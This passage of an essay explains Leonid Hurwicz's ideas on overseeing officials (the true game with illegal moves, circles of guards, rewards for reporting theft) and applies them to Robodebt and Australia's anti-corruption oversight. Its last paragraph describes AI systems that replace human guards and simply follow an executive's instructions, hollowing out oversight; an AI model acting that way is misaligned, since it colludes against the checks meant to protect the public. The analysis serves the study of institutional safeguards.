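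The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed the problem of overseeing those in charge in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a husband can't keep his wife faithful by setting guards over her, since he can't trust the guards. A speaker in Plato's *Republic* finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz disagreed with Plato's speaker because officials clearly need oversight, and with Juvenal because many rules hold up reasonably well in practice.

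He distinguished the game a rule-maker wants people to play from the true game, which also includes the illegal moves. In the intended game, the bank's chief executive can only ask the risk department to approve a new cut-off score. In the true game, he can also threaten the approver or privately try to influence the auditor. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones, which is possible even if everyone involved is selfish.

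Hurwicz's example was an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. The arrests helped the judicial officials' careers and protected them from blame, so they needn't have been unusually honest. Voters who remove a corrupt official can have a similar effect, because the next one has a selfish reason to behave.

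The chain of guards can also form a circle. Hurwicz imagined three guards protecting a treasure, with each guard watched by another. The first guard watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second, so no fourth guard is needed.

The aftermath of Robodebt provides a small example of oversight that didn't depend on the good intentions of the people in charge. In June 2024 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The independent inspector who oversees the anti-corruption commission had the power to examine the file, which she needed to establish that its head had stayed involved in the decision despite a conflict of interest. The anti-corruption commission brought in a retired judge to reconsider, and in February 2025 it announced that it would investigate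 all six.

### What the circle still assumes

Hurwicz himself said that the circle of guards works if watching makes people truthful. A guard who sees only what the other guards show him cannot check them. The Ombudsman was watching the Robodebt departments in 2017, for example, but they misled him.

Each guard also needs a power that the others can't take away. Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017, and the government didn't renew it. It is unclear whether his rulings had anything to do with this, but a tribunal member who wanted another term might have concluded that similar rulings would put it at risk.

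At least one guard must gain more by reporting a theft than by colluding in it. Suppose the treasure is worth £900,000 and an outsider pays £150,000 to any guard who reports a theft. If three guards share the treasure equally, each gets £300,000, so a selfish guard stays quiet. If nine guards share it, each gets £100,000 and would do better to report the others. A larger circle is therefore harder to corrupt if the first thief needs every guard's silence. If each guard watches only his neighbour, and not very closely, the thief may need to pay only one or two of them.

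The example also needs someone outside the circle who wants the theft to stop and will pay the reward. Selfish guardians can protect a group only if someone with power stands to gain from protecting it. For governments, this is usually the public, who have to learn about the harm and care about it. Australians knew a good deal about Robodebt by the 2019 election, but the people it harmed were a minority, and many voters may have had other priorities.

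AI could weaken the circle in the way Davidson and his co-authors fear. Nine guards are hard to corrupt because they are people with separate interests. If the chief executive replaces eight of them with AI systems that follow his instructions, he only has to persuade the one remaining person, though the organisation chart may still show nine guards.
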